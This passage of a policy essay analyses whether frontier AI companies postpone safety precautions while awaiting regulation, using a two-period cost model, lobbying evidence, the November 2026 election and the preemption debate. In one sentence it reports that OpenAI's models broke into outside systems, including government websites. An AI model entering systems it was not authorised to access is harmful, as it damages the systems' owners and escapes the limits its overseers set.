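Unlike a possible safety standard, a possible ban gives a company less reason to invest in safeguards for the models it would cover, just as a utility might not put a scrubber on a plant that climate law could soon close. The company may also hurry to train such models before the ban takes effect. In October Anthropic warned investors that some proposed laws could nationalise frontier AI or force companies to shut it down. The warning is weak evidence of what Anthropic's leaders expect, because companies selling shares try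 to list every serious risk.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could act without a new law, because consumer protection law already lets it pursue companies that mislead customers. A company that breaks a safety promise could therefore face legal action, which may encourage companies to keep their promises or to make vaguer ones. In October the FTC demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about security incidents and safeguards, and it later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

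In November Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. The new Congress meets in January 2027, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that its incoming committee leaders have already promised to investigate AI companies. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats need at least four Republicans. Overriding a Trump veto would take about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Democrats also have not decided whether to set up a special committee on AI, which some of their own committee leaders oppose.

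The election therefore made a federal law more likely but not certain, and did little to settle what the law would require. The administration's plans are also hard to prepare for. In September, advocacy groups used ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) to ask the White House to publish its framework for reviewing frontier models, so that Congress could use it in drafting a law.

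### Whether companies changed course

OpenAI paused training of its most capable models on 25 September and said three days later that, because of safety concerns, it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Congress was blocking bills at the time, so the prospect of a federal law is unlikely to have prompted either decision. OpenAI's models had recently broken into outside systems, including government websites, and Florida was trying to stop the company from developing new models without independent safety guardrails.

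The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had earlier dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of model testing to keep releases on schedule. If the report is right, the company neglected oversight because of competition or impatience, and corrected this after an accident.

Anthropic's six-week delay and the proposals by Pachocki and Kaplan all came after the election. They might be self-regulation meant to pre-empt a law, since in Lyon and Maxwell's model an industry can resume voluntary cuts once a law becomes very likely. But Amodei had called for a slowdown in September, before the election, and in June he had asked for binding rules, which a company trying to prevent a law would be unlikely to do.

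The clearest change is in lobbying, which grew quickly in the third quarter, before anyone knew the election result. Nobody can compare that growth with spending on safety over the same period. Anthropic has come closest to making this possible by publishing a snapshot of how it divides its computing power, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Regular figures of this kind, with safety research as a separate category, could show whether a developer's spending changes with the political outlook.

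### Whether a company can lobby against a rule and still wait for it

A company that tries to defeat every proposed rule may still be leaving safety to regulators. It may expect a rule to pass eventually, lobby to weaken or delay it, and meanwhile postpone a precaution because it does not know what the rule will require.

In the two-period model, either kind of lobbying can benefit a firm. Suppose, as before, that a safeguard costs 10, complying later costs 13, a rule is 80% likely, and an early safeguard has only a 10% chance of satisfying it. The firm with private benefits of 6 in each period waits and expects to lose 5.6. If lobbying halved the chance of a rule to 40%, the firm would install the safeguard early and expect to lose 2.68. If lobbying instead raised to 90% the chance that the firm's early safeguard would satisfy the rule, the firm would install it early and expect to gain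 0.96.

The firm with benefits of 3, which would never install the safeguard without a rule, has different priorities:

| Firm | Would install the safeguard if it expected no rule | Value of halving the chance of a rule | Value of getting its safeguard accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits of 6 | Yes | 2.92 | 6.56 |
| Benefits of 3 | No | 4.00 | 2.96 |

Both firms gain by fighting the rule, so opposition alone doesn't show whether a firm is deferring. But the deferring firm gains more than twice as much from shaping the rule as from defeating it, while the firm that was never going to act gains more from defeating it. This comparison assumes that both kinds of lobbying are equally hard, and it leaves out competitors. Even so, it suggests that what a company asks for is better evidence of whether it is deferring than how much it spends.

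OpenAI's 2025 proposal would have removed state rules and made federal cooperation voluntary. That fits a company trying to avoid the burden of binding rules better than one waiting to learn what those rules would be. Leading the Future's campaign against state rules fits the same explanation, but its money came from investors and an executive, whose aims may differ from OpenAI's.

Anthropic's proposals look more like an attempt to shape a rule. They include risk reports and outside evaluators, which Anthropic already uses, so much of its existing work would comply with a law based on them. But a company can also want such a law because it would burden rivals, and wanting it does not show that the company has postponed anything. The proposal for stronger security is the most interesting here, because Anthropic now treats protection against state-backed thieves as a standard for the whole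 industry. If Anthropic would spend more on that protection once a law settled the details, its records might show a jump in spending, but competition alone could also explain the jump.

### One national standard or many

Companies that favour a federal override argue that one national standard would be safer than many state laws. A catastrophe would not stop at a state border, and federal agencies have classified knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks that California and New York lack. The June 2026 order, for instance, set up classified tests of AI models, according to AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026). Complying with 50 sets of rules would also leave safety staff less time to work on safety.

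A single standard could also reduce deferral, because a company that knows which rule will apply can invest early with less risk that another state will demand something different.

Critics answer that companies often ask for the override before anyone has written the standard. A law that cancelled SB 53 and created no regulator, as the White House framework might, would leave developers with fewer duties. Such a law would not meet the condition Anthropic set in June for an override. The company also wanted states to keep control of subjects the federal law did not cover, such as child safety.

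The burden of complying with many state laws on catastrophic risk is also easy to overstate, because New York amended its law to match California's, and the largest developers must follow European rules whatever Congress does. The argument about this burden would be stronger if state laws diverged. Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November, and Lau and colleagues think states may act faster than Congress. Smith also expects differences between state laws to survive the change in Congress.

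Repeated attempts to override state rules may themselves encourage companies to put off precautions. A developer deciding whether to hire a state-approved auditor has to consider what the state will require and whether Congress will cancel the requirement. The owners of coal plants in Florida, Minnesota and Texas faced similar uncertainty and postponed installing scrubbers. Congress could reduce the uncertainty without settling a full federal standard by promising that any later law would accept audits already completed under state rules.
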